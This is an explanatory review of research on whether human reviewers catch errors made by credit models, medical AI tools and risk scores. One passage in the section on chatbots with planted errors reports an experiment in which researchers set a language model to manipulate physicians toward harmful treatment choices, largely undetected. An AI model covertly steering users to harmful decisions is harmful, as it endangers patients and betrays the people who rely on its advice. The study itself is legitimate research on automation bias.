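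The data contain no rejected applicants, because Chinese privacy law stopped the company from keeping their details. The missing cases affect the comparison only if the model approved the applicant and the officer rejected them. The company told the researchers that such cases were rare. Liu would like to see the number, and suggests that it would matter little below 5 per cent but would call for much more caution at 20 or 30 per cent.

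Generous lending may also be safer for this company than for others. It recovers nearly all the money it lends, partly because China has no personal bankruptcy and partly because its debt collectors may shame borrowers by contacting their relatives and business associates. The profit figures do not include the harm this does to borrowers.

Liu proposes tests that rely less on invented outcomes. Researchers could check whether an officer's changes predict how late borrowers pay, or compare applicants whose risk scores were just above or below the model's approval cut-off.

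### Which changes helped

Chen and colleagues focused more on when officers add value than on how much they add on average. They sorted the officers' written comments by the kind of soft information they contained, and looked for signs of agency problems, distrust of the model and tiredness. The table shows some of their results converted into yuan.

| Feature of the loan | Difference in the officer's estimated contribution per 100,000 yuan lent |
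|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | +460 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +440 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +220 |
| Officer noted the prospects of the business | +220 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −1,000 |
| Officer was behind on approvals that day | −700 |
| Customer officer worked in a remote area | −600 |
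| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1,470 |
| Officer asked for documents the model had processed | −480 |
| Officer decided at a peak hour | −230 |

The figures for soft information are plausible but probably too high. Liu points out that officers may approve some applicants only because they heard something good about them, and the data leave out applicants they rejected after hearing something bad. An officer who has already decided to approve a loan also has a reason to write down whatever supports that decision.

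The figure for shared origins is more convincing. The company assigned applications to officers at random, so chance largely determined whether an officer and a borrower came from the same province. Borrowers from the provinces where many officers grew up may differ from other borrowers, but favouritism is a reasonable explanation. Chen and colleagues note that if a shared background had mainly given officers useful information, it should have raised their contribution.

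The evidence that officers distrust the model is weaker. Chen and colleagues treat requests for documents the model has already processed as a sign of algorithm aversion, but a careful reviewer might request the same documents to check the model's facts. They also treat loans to people who already owe money elsewhere as a sign of aversion, because they think officers should know that the model handles complicated cases better. Officers did contribute least on these loans, which is consistent with the car-loan experiment, but the reason may be a lack of skill rather than distrust.

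### Paying officers by volume

Suppose a lender earns 800 yuan if a borrower repays a loan and loses 5,000 yuan if he defaults. The lender should approve him only if his chance of default is below 800 ÷ (800 + 5,000), or about 14 per cent. An officer who earns 40 yuan for each approval and loses nothing after a default does best by approving everyone. If she also loses 290 yuan for each default, she breaks even when the chance of default is 40 ÷ 290, or about 14 per cent, the same as the lender.

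An officer paid only for loan volume may override a rejection even when she agrees with the model about the risk. The override will look like a prediction error in the records, but training her to predict better would not prevent it. But if the penalty for defaults is too large, she will turn away good borrowers, and nobody will see those mistakes.

The Zhejiang company made its officers compete by showing on a large screen in the meeting room how many loans each had approved that day. An officer's decisions added less to profit when her count was below the median for the same part of the day in the previous week. The company also paid bonuses, but until mid-2024 it had no formal policy linking officers' evaluations to the quality of their loans.

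On 1 July 2024, the lender began to give equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on the loans that officer had approved in the previous 12 months. After the change, comments about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains than before. Shared origins and remote customer officers no longer had a clear effect.

Other problems got worse. Officers who were behind on approvals lost more money than before, perhaps because the number of loans still counted for half of their evaluation. Results also worsened on loans to people with other debts and loans approved at peak hours. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers relied less on the model once their pay depended more on the quality of their decisions, and that the added responsibility tired them. But the new evaluation may not have caused all of these changes, because the study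 has no comparison group and, at about the same time, the company separated the loan department from the staff who recruit borrowers.

A bank that employs loan officers for what they learn about borrowers may also get little of that information if it pays them to approve loans quickly. Costello and colleagues cite Agarwal and Ben-David (2018), who found that rewards for bringing in new loans led officers to disregard soft information and rely more on hard information. Loan performance later fell.

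### Verification at LendingClub

LendingClub, an American online lending platform, has staff verify some applications after its algorithm has assessed them. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) uses the platform's data from 2007 to 2020 to test whether these checks add information to the algorithm's assessment. Verified borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles. The increases also predicted who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's prediction.

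A higher interest rate can itself cause a default by making the loan harder to repay. Woo and colleagues used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding to separate this effect from real differences in risk. They concluded that the increases mostly reflected risk the algorithm had missed.

The result depends on how LendingClub chose whom to verify. Woo and colleagues state that it selected some borrowers at random "even when additional review is not required", which implies that other borrowers were verified because review was required. They also describe the variation as "quasi-random" and match borrowers on their credit profiles. If the choice had been purely random, verified and unverified borrowers would have been alike on average without matching.

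If LendingClub verified some people because of a warning sign missing from the researchers' data, those people might have paid more and defaulted more often whatever the staff thought of them. The staff would then seem to have spotted a risk that LendingClub had already flagged. A comparison limited to people LendingClub is known to have picked at random would avoid this problem.

Even if staff can tell which borrowers are riskier, they may not set better rates, because they could still charge all borrowers too much. Woo and colleagues think some of the increase in rates was precautionary, because staff feared blame or were unsure about the algorithm. If staff do overcharge, LendingClub might do better by feeding their assessments into the algorithm than by letting them set the rate.

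### Shocks outside the training data

A credit model learns from past loans, so it may fail when conditions differ from any in its data. The term for this in Review of Finance is model risk. The COVID-19 pandemic was an extreme example. A waiter who had never missed a payment could lose his income overnight when restaurants closed, and no earlier loan in the data would have helped the model predict it.

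Khoei argues in *When Models Fail* (2026) that human underwriters protect lenders against such shocks. She examined millions of American car loans from 23 lenders, 12 of them owned by car manufacturers. Some lenders used a cut-off to decide whether an application went to a person or was handled automatically. Khoei compared how loans to applicants just above and just below a cut-off performed before and after the pandemic began. Defaults on the automated loans rose after it began, relative to those handled by a person, especially among high-risk borrowers.

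Khoei also found that when the economy changed suddenly, lenders that relied entirely on automation faced a higher risk of default than those that used human underwriters as well. The fully automated lenders charged higher prices too, which she interprets as passing some of the model risk on to borrowers.

The comparison between lenders is the weaker of the two, because lenders that keep human underwriters may differ in other ways. For instance, they may have been quicker to let struggling borrowers postpone payments. The comparison around the cut-offs largely avoids this problem, since both groups of borrowers dealt with the same lender.

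Khoei's results are compatible with those of Jansen and colleagues. In the car-loan experiment, the algorithm had its largest advantage on risky loans, and during the pandemic, automated underwriting deteriorated most among high-risk borrowers. A lender might therefore profit from automating these loans in ordinary years and lose some of the gain in a crisis. To decide whether to keep human underwriters, it would have to estimate how often such crises occur and how much they cost.

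Like the experiment, Khoei's study compares loans that people assessed with loans that a system assessed. It does not show that an officer in April 2020 would have known which of the model's recommendations to reject. A shock also affects many predictions at once, so a lender may be able to tighten the cut-off for everyone or suspend the model instead of correcting predictions one by one. The lender would still need people who understand lending well enough to notice that the model has stopped working, but this is a different task from reviewing individual applications.

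### Advice from a banker

A person with the final say can make an algorithm's output more persuasive without making it more accurate. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering offering its customers investments in personal loans. The researchers built a model that recommended how to invest, and bankers could change its recommendations. The bankers significantly changed the type of advice but not its average quality.

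The researchers then invited customers in the bank's branches to invest money provided for the experiment. Each customer made a first decision, received advice and decided again. Customers were randomly given the model's own advice, the bankers' version with its origin explained, or the bankers' version labelled simply as human advice.

Customers followed the bankers' version of the advice more closely than the model's, especially for riskier investments. Knowing that the bankers had used AI made no significant difference. A further online experiment suggested that people felt more comfortable with the advice because a person had been involved, although they did not think the bankers had improved it.

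In this case the extra trust left customers better off because the advice was worth following, but bad advice might have persuaded them just as easily. A bank that cites customer satisfaction as proof that its human check works may only be measuring how much customers like having a banker involved. It needs to know how many of the model's mistakes the banker corrected.

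## Doctors reviewing AI readings and diagnoses

Medical researchers often use planted errors to measure how well doctors catch an algorithm's mistakes. In the usual design, doctors diagnose cases with no advice, correct advice, or wrong advice presented in the same way, without knowing which advice is wrong.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested 111 novice medical students. Some saw no explanation, some a correct AI explanation and some a misleading one. Misleading explanations made students significantly less accurate, but correct ones did not make them significantly more accurate. Novices may know too little to use a correct explanation, so the result may not apply to doctors.

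### What the fall in accuracy measures

Suppose doctors are right in 75 per cent of cases without advice, 90 per cent with correct advice and 50 per cent with wrong advice. The 50 per cent is the share of planted errors that they replace with the right diagnosis. It is also the detection rate if the question has only two possible answers. If there are more, the detection rate may be higher, because a doctor can reject the wrong advice and still choose another wrong diagnosis.

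Some doctors who followed the wrong advice would have made a mistake anyway, and the fall in correct diagnoses from 75 to 50 per cent does not include them. On balance, in 25 of every 100 cases, the advice led a doctor to make a wrong diagnosis when she would otherwise have made the right one.

The three figures also show when the advice is worth having. If the AI is right in a share q of cases, doctors who see its advice will be right in a share

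0.90 × q + 0.50 × (1 − q).

Doctors with AI advice would be more accurate than doctors alone, who are right 75 per cent of the time, if the AI is right more than 62.5 per cent of the time. They would also be more accurate than the AI alone if it is right less than about 83 per cent of the time. With an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, doctors would reach 82 per cent, which is better than either alone. With one that is right 95 per cent of the time, they would reach only 88 per cent, which is worse than the AI alone. The calculation assumes that doctors respond to advice in the same way however often it is wrong, and that the AI's real errors are no harder to spot than the planted ones.

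Many studies have no group that works without advice. In this example, they would measure only the 40-point gap between correct and wrong advice, and 15 of those points come from the help that correct advice gave. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure accuracy without advice. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable, but this must refer to the odds unless participants were right less than 10 per cent of the time without advice. A tenfold rise in the odds would raise a person's accuracy from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent.

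Researchers often write the advice or simulate the AI so they can choose which errors reviewers see. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave physicians chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes inaccurate. Human experts had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Comparing physicians' responses under the two labels separates the effect of the advice itself from the effect of believing it came from an AI.

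Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* covers a later experiment in which 132 radiologists and 88 other physicians each read eight chest X-rays with suggestions from a simulated assistant. They also saw each patient's clinical history, which made the task more like ordinary work.

### Mammograms with the wrong category

In the best-known imaging experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether experienced readers resist wrong advice better than beginners. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

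*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. It gives these results:

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
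| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, but the most experienced readers were more than twice as likely as beginners to correct an error. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy with a good tool would have had little evidence of this difference. Even the most experienced readers gave the wrong rating to more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion.

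The falls in accuracy overstate the harm from incorrect suggestions if correct ones raised the radiologists' accuracy above its usual level. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have made the radiologists trust the tool more than they would trust an unfamiliar product, although a hospital tool that is usually right would build trust in much the same way.

### Why accurate predictions did not help radiologists

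Wrong AI advice can do harm even when nobody inserted it deliberately. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past Stanford patients and estimate the probability that each patient had various conditions. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used.

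The experiment used CheXpert, an AI model from 2019 trained on about 224,000 X-rays. The results are therefore better evidence of how radiologists use predictions than of what current software can do.

To mark the answers, the researchers needed to know which patients had each condition. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, a patient may get it only if a radiologist recommends a follow-up, which is the selective labels problem again. The researchers therefore asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every case, and counted a condition as present if the probabilities they gave averaged above 50 per cent.

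By this standard, the AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their own estimates towards them, closing about 18 per cent of the usual gap, but on average they became no more accurate and took 4 per cent longer.

The clinical history reduced the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4 per cent, or roughly one percentage point on an average gap of 22. For example, a shadow on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood, and a history of persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely. The study gives some direct support to the argument from private information, which the research that Grove and Meehl collected had seemed to count against.

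Even this small gain may overstate how much the history helped, because the specialists who set the standard had read it too. If a note in the file misled both groups in the same way, the radiologists would agree with the specialists more often without being more accurate. Letting the specialists read the history also made the test harder for the AI, which had only the image.

On average, the AI's predictions had about zero effect on radiologists' performance, because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The predictions helped when they gave a condition a very low probability and did harm when they gave it a middling one. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but harmed the performance of those who had been confident that the patient did not have the condition.

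Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern by two mistakes in weighing evidence. They describe how a radiologist updates her opinion with the equation

log odds after advice = b × weight of the AI's evidence + d × log odds before advice.

The weight of the AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. An ideal reader would have b (how much she counts the AI's evidence) and d (how much she counts her own) both equal to 1, and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to her. The researchers estimated that d was close to 1 but b was lower, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The radiologists also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

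Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and thinks this patient has a 50 per cent chance of having it. The AI then gives a probability of 30 per cent. That is three times the usual rate, so if she treats it as independent evidence, she will multiply her odds by almost four and reach 79 per cent. If she gives it half weight, she will reach about 66 per cent.

But the AI's estimate already takes the shadow into account. If it usually estimates about 60 per cent for patients who have both such a shadow and the condition, and less for those with a harmless shadow, then 30 per cent suggests that this shadow is harmless. She should have lowered her estimate instead of raising it.

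Giving the AI too little weight could not have caused this by itself. A radiologist who adjusts her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough, still makes better decisions than she would without the advice. She does worse only if she adjusts it too far or in the wrong direction, which can happen when she counts the same evidence twice. Green and Chen's crowdworkers made a similar mistake when they raised the algorithm's risk estimate for a defendant because of a criminal record that was already factored into the estimate.

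Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. Offering some of the radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, and the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the X-rays at Stanford. The participants did not generally distrust the AI either. They had studied 50 examples of its output before they began, and only 16 per cent of those who answered a survey at the end thought it was inaccurate.

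A reader who correctly weighed the radiologist's estimate and the AI's would have had an AUC of 0.88, only slightly better than the 0.85 for the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

### Chatbots with planted errors

A language model can give reasons for a diagnosis and answer questions about it, so a doctor has more to check than a single category or number. Early trials tested only whether access to a language model helped doctors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one from 2024, in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent for physicians with a language model and 74 per cent for those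 with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

The physicians with access to the model must therefore have left much of its good advice unused. They may have rejected it, or they may not have asked the questions that would have produced it. We can't tell which without knowing what each physician saw.

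In later trials, researchers planted errors in the model's advice. NEJM Clinician summarises one with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They assessed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers had inserted serious clinical errors into the suggestions for a randomly chosen group of the physicians, and this group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

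The course evidently did not fully protect the physicians from ChatGPT's errors. The trial cannot show whether it helped at all, because every participant had taken it. Only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the difference between the groups understates the effect on those who did. For example, if the average score fell by 7 points and the errors affected only the physicians who consulted ChatGPT, their scores fell by about 10 points on average.

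Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of deliberately harmful AI advice in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, a preprint posted on 7 October 2026 that has not been peer reviewed. In the experiment, 225 physicians from 42 countries made a series of decisions about diagnosis and treatment in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. Each physician used the same language model, which the researchers had instructed to steer physicians towards correct options in one condition and harmful options in the other. A consensus of experts had decided which options were correct and which were harmful.

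Physicians made harmful decisions at 49 per cent of the targeted points when the model's advice was harmful, and at 2 per cent when it was correct. The share of correct decisions was 83 per cent with correct advice and 25 per cent with harmful advice. About a quarter of decisions under harmful advice were neither harmful nor correct, so counting every rejection of the harmful option as a success would roughly double the physicians' measured success rate.

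Only two of the 225 doctors suspected that the AI was systematically steering or manipulating them. Of the 190 who made at least one harmful decision under its influence, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 did, but doctors who notice something odd about an AI may still accept its next suggestion.

These figures are close to a worst case, because the model was set up to mislead physicians throughout the conversation, whereas a chatbot's ordinary mistakes are not deliberate. The experiment also compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so the 83 per cent may include some decisions that physicians would have got wrong alone. But this is unlikely to explain most of the 58-point fall, because physicians would have to do very badly in their own field without advice. The result is strong evidence that giving physicians the final say does not by itself protect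 patients from a system set up to mislead.

Doctors may sense that an AI's advice is poor and still fail to improve on it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases from real admission records, then tried again after seeing a language model's answer and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the answer was biased, they tended to rate it as neutral or poor, but their second diagnosis was often no better than the first and sometimes worse. Seeing the model's reasoning did not help.

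A physician who was right the first time should ignore a misleading answer, so an unchanged diagnosis isn't always a failure. The estimates are also extremely imprecise. The main odds ratio was 46, with a margin of error from about 6 to nearly 5,900, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

The reasoning may have failed to help because doctors could not easily check it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Loan officers, by contrast, corrected more errors when an algorithm's reasons contradicted its recommendation. A chatbot can give a wrong diagnosis and reasons consistent with it, leaving the doctor no contradiction to notice.

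Most of these trials used written cases with the facts already gathered. In real consultations, doctors decide what to ask and examine, and an early suggestion may stop them from looking for the fact that would refute it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an assistant that listened to simulated consultations and made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient. This study too found signs of over-reliance.

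### Does experience protect?

Evidence is mixed on whether experience helps doctors catch AI errors. Very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong AI suggestions on mammograms as beginners did, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often. But Barrit and colleagues found that clinical experience gave no clear protection against AI errors.

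The type of advice may explain the difference. An experienced radiologist can form an opinion of a mammogram before the suggested category has much influence. A chatbot gives a physician arguments as well as conclusions, and a persuasive argument may work on an expert as well as on a beginner. The participants also differed. Everyone in the chatbot experiment worked in neurocritical care, so it compared specialists with more experienced specialists and provides little evidence of how a specialist would compare with a newly qualified doctor.

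Experience also seems to be a poor guide to who will benefit from AI overall. Yu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data from the chest X-ray experiment and, according to Agarwal and colleagues, could not predict the effect of AI assistance from radiologists' characteristics or from how well they did without it. This is consistent with the mammogram result, because a radiologist who rejects most advice will be good at resisting the AI's errors but will also lose the benefit of its correct predictions, and these effects may cancel out.

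### Errors in real hospitals

Hospitals were using computers to read electrocardiograms, or heart tracings, long before they used chatbots. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10 per cent of cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent blood clots.

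Clinicians therefore rejected about three-quarters of the errors, far more than the mammogram readers did. The tracing may have made this easier, because a trained clinician can see from it whether the rhythm is regular. But a study like this can count only the errors that somebody later recognised. If both the clinicians and the researchers missed the subtlest errors, the true detection rate was lower.

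*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) is a much larger and newer study. It followed nearly 400 radiologists who read more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can be fatal, while a hospital system gradually introduced an AI tool approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Radiologists agreed with the tool 84 per cent of the time when it flagged a clot and 97 per cent of the time when it found none.

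The 3 per cent could include a large share of the clots, because most scans probably show none. If the tool flagged 100 of every 1,000 scans, radiologists would confirm clots in 84 of those scans and report clots in another 27 of the 900 it had cleared. If they were right each time, they would have found about a quarter of all the clots without the tool's help.

Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the tool's positive findings at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. The rejection rates alone fit either explanation.

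If radiologists reject 300 of 1,000 flagged scans in one period and 120 of 1,000 in a later one, their accuracy could have improved or worsened. If 120 of the flags in each period are false alarms, the radiologists wrongly rejected at least 180 correct flags at first and may have made no mistakes later. If 300 are false alarms, they may have made no mistakes at first but later accepted at least 180 false alarms. The tool or the mix of patients may also have changed between the two periods.

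Patient mortality did not change. This is reassuring but not decisive, because patients die of many causes and the harm from an unnecessary course of blood thinners is usually not fatal. Workload could have encouraged either response, since each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled while the time per diagnosis stayed about the same.

The radiologists also differed greatly from one another. Some rejected half of the clots the tool flagged, while others accepted nearly all. If they read similar scans, at least one group must have been wrong about many patients. Women were 6 percentage points less likely than men to override the tool, and radiologists who used it a moderate amount agreed with it more often than those who used it a lot or a little. Because these comparisons measure only how often radiologists agreed with the tool, they don't show who was the better reviewer.

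To find out, the hospital system could ask specialists to reread a random sample of the flagged scans from both years, without telling them what the tool or the first radiologist had concluded. Suppose that false alarms made up a larger share of the flags radiologists accepted in the second year than in the first. If the tool had not become less accurate, the most likely explanation would be that the radiologists were checking less carefully.

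## Caseworkers, teachers and admissions staff checking scores

In the mammogram experiment, researchers planted errors for radiologists to review. Researchers could not ethically do the same to staff who handle reports of child abuse, but in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault produced wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test whether staff followed wrong scores less often than right ones.

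### A fault at a child-abuse hotline

Call workers at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, produced by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. One of the tool's models predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and another predicts whether someone will report the child again. Workers see the highest score that either model gives to any child in the report. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool also shows a flag, and workers need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

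Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries were returning zeros instead of facts about the people involved. If a father had two earlier child-welfare cases and the query found none, a report that should have scored 18 and carried a flag might have shown a score of 13 and no flag. The researchers recalculated the scores from the correct data to compare them with the scores workers saw.

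A wrong score in this study is one the tool would not have given if its data had been right. This differs from a wrong prediction, which can occur even when the score is calculated correctly. Workers had a good chance of finding these errors because they knew what the caller had said and could still open the county's own records, which the fault had not affected. Those records held hundreds of items on matters such as criminal history and past contact with child welfare.

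The tool had some influence on which reports workers investigated. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after its launch, but the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent among reports that should have been flagged and fell among those with low or moderate scores.

However, the workers also used their own judgment. Among reports that showed a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher than the one shown, and about 30 per cent of the rest. The two rates would have been the same if workers had relied on the displayed score alone. The results of the investigations suggest that they chose well. More than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range.

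This is among the strongest evidence for human review. The reviewers were professionals making real decisions, nobody had told them to watch for errors, and the errors came from the system. They had also changed their decisions in response to the tool, so they did not avoid its mistakes simply by ignoring it.

### Missing flags and mistaken flags

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) reanalysed the hotline's decisions with statistical models that adjust for the type of allegation, the month and the worker. It counted 10,946 reports after the launch, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

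| | Flag shown | No flag shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Should have had a flag** | 891 | 1,958 |
| **Should not have had a flag** | 41 | 8,056 |

The fault removed the flag from more than two-thirds of the reports that should have had one. Workers investigated 77 per cent of these reports overall, compared with 65 per cent of similar reports before the tool existed, and the share was about the same whether or not the flag appeared. The missing flags therefore seem to have done little harm, perhaps partly because the displayed scores were often still high. Scores were wrong by more than 5 points in only 10 per cent of cases.

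The evidence about mistaken flags is much weaker, because the later analysis found only 41 of them. De-Arteaga and colleagues reported that workers investigated 57 per cent of reports with a mistaken flag, compared with 66 per cent of all flagged reports. The lower rate may mean that workers caught some of the mistakes, but if it comes from about 41 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 71 per cent.

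In the 2022 analysis, the odds of an investigation were more than twice as high for reports with a mistaken flag as for similar reports without one, and the resulting investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met Fogliato and colleagues' standard for statistical significance, but they take both as a hint of automation bias. The rule could encourage this bias, because a worker who doubts a flag has to persuade a supervisor, while one who accepts it only has to order a visit.

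### Did the workers notice the errors?

The fault replaced facts with zeros, which distorted scores most for families with long histories, so families whose scores were too low tended to be at higher risk. Even compared with other reports that had the same correct score, their reports were more likely to lead to services or a reopened case. A worker who read the file without looking at the score would have investigated many of these families too.

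Workers may therefore have made the right decision without realising that the score was wrong. That helps the family but doesn't get the tool fixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, which implies that they had not. An agency's staff could correct hundreds of cases this way, and the agency could still go months without learning that its software is broken.

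Selective labels are a problem here too. If a worker trusted a low score and left a child in danger, the study would not count that as a failure. The decision to offer services is also a social worker's judgment, and may rest on the same family history that led the call worker to investigate. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of danger than an independent outcome, such as a later hospital visit.

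De-Arteaga and colleagues think three features of the hotline may have helped, though they could not test any of them. Workers could see the original records. Many had learned to screen reports before the tool arrived, so they could read those records without it. The tool also gave only a score, without a summary of the facts, which might have persuaded workers not to look further. New staff who have always had a score might do worse, but the study cannot show whether they would.

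Distrust may also have helped. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises research in which the hotline's workers said they had been told little about how the tool worked. They considered it unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly, and they made a collaborative game of working it out. Workers who think a tool is unreliable have a good reason to read the file. But their distrust could also lead them to reject correct scores, and the study of the fault provides no reliable way to measure how often that happened.

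*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of how staff use scores, because it analyses word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. If Allegheny's workers did the same, a fault that turned a 19 into a 12 would have done little damage, because they would have relied on their own reading of the case. A fault that turned a 12 into a 19 would have been more dangerous, which fits the hints about mistaken flags.

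### Racial gaps are a poor measure of errors

Human review also changed which families the county investigated. In a 2022 study of the same hotline, Cheng and colleagues found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 per cent under the workers' decisions but would have been 20 per cent under the algorithm alone. Fogliato and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. The workers selected 62 per cent of reports involving a Black child and 53 per cent of the others, while the tool alone would have selected 66 and 51 per cent if it had chosen the same number of reports.

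A smaller gap does not by itself mean fewer errors. Suppose the algorithm recommends investigating ten Black families and workers decide against it. The gap shrinks by the same amount whether the workers spared all ten families a needless and sometimes traumatic visit or left all of their children in danger. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to know what happened to the children in families that workers chose not to investigate. Fogliato and colleagues found that workers responded to changes in the score in much the same way for Black children and others, so the smaller gap probably came from other facts that workers considered.

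A tool can also correct staff errors. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection by Grimon and Mills, giving workers access to a risk score reduced the racial gap in investigations of children with low scores. The researchers suggest that a low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. If so, the tool corrected the workers' error, whereas in Allegheny the workers appear to have limited a disparity the tool created.

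### Marks that were too harsh

Reviewers may treat the same error differently depending on who they think made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's answers to an exercise in the subject they teach, with a mark of 5 out of 10, and then gave the mark they thought the work deserved.

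The mark of 5 was always wrong, and the teacher had a list showing which of the five parts of the answer were correct. In the harsh version four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8, and in the lenient version only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system. They had written the errors themselves, after checking that these resembled mistakes ChatGPT-4o made when marking such work.

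When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought an AI had given it. The gap was therefore 0.20 points, or 14 per cent, larger under the AI label. The study's main figure is 22 per cent, which comes from a regression that puts the difference at 0.30 points. Random assignment should usually keep these two estimates close, and here they differ, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

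Teachers did not do very well under either label, even though they only had to count the correct parts. The suggested mark was 3 points too low, so an average gap of 1.39 means they removed just over half of the error, and a gap of 1.59 means just under half. Some may have thought the incorrect part deserved a heavier penalty, but that would affect both groups equally. They also had little at stake, since the student's mark did not depend on their answer and their only reward was a 50-cent donation to charity.

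When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. Teachers corrected the AI's generosity about as well as a colleague's.

Goulas and colleagues propose that teachers let a harsh mark stand when they believe the AI is competent and responsible. After marking the work, the teachers rated the source on its intentions, ability, fairness and responsibility, and on how well they understood its reasoning. The researchers calculate that perceived ability and responsibility account for more than half of the label's effect on harsh marks. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says that people take strictness as a sign of competence and do not give a lenient AI the same benefit of the doubt.

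The ratings do not fit this explanation well. If strictness had made the AI seem more competent, teachers should have rated it higher when its mark was harsh than when it was lenient. They rated it about the same in both versions, and much less favourably than the colleague, whose ratings did change with the harshness of the mark. Teachers also gave the ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

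The effect might instead come from how teachers treat colleagues. A teacher may feel confident correcting a colleague who has been unfair to a student, but less sure she understands why a machine took marks off. The experiment had no group that marked the same work without any suggestion, so it can't show whether the AI label made teachers worse or the colleague label made them better.

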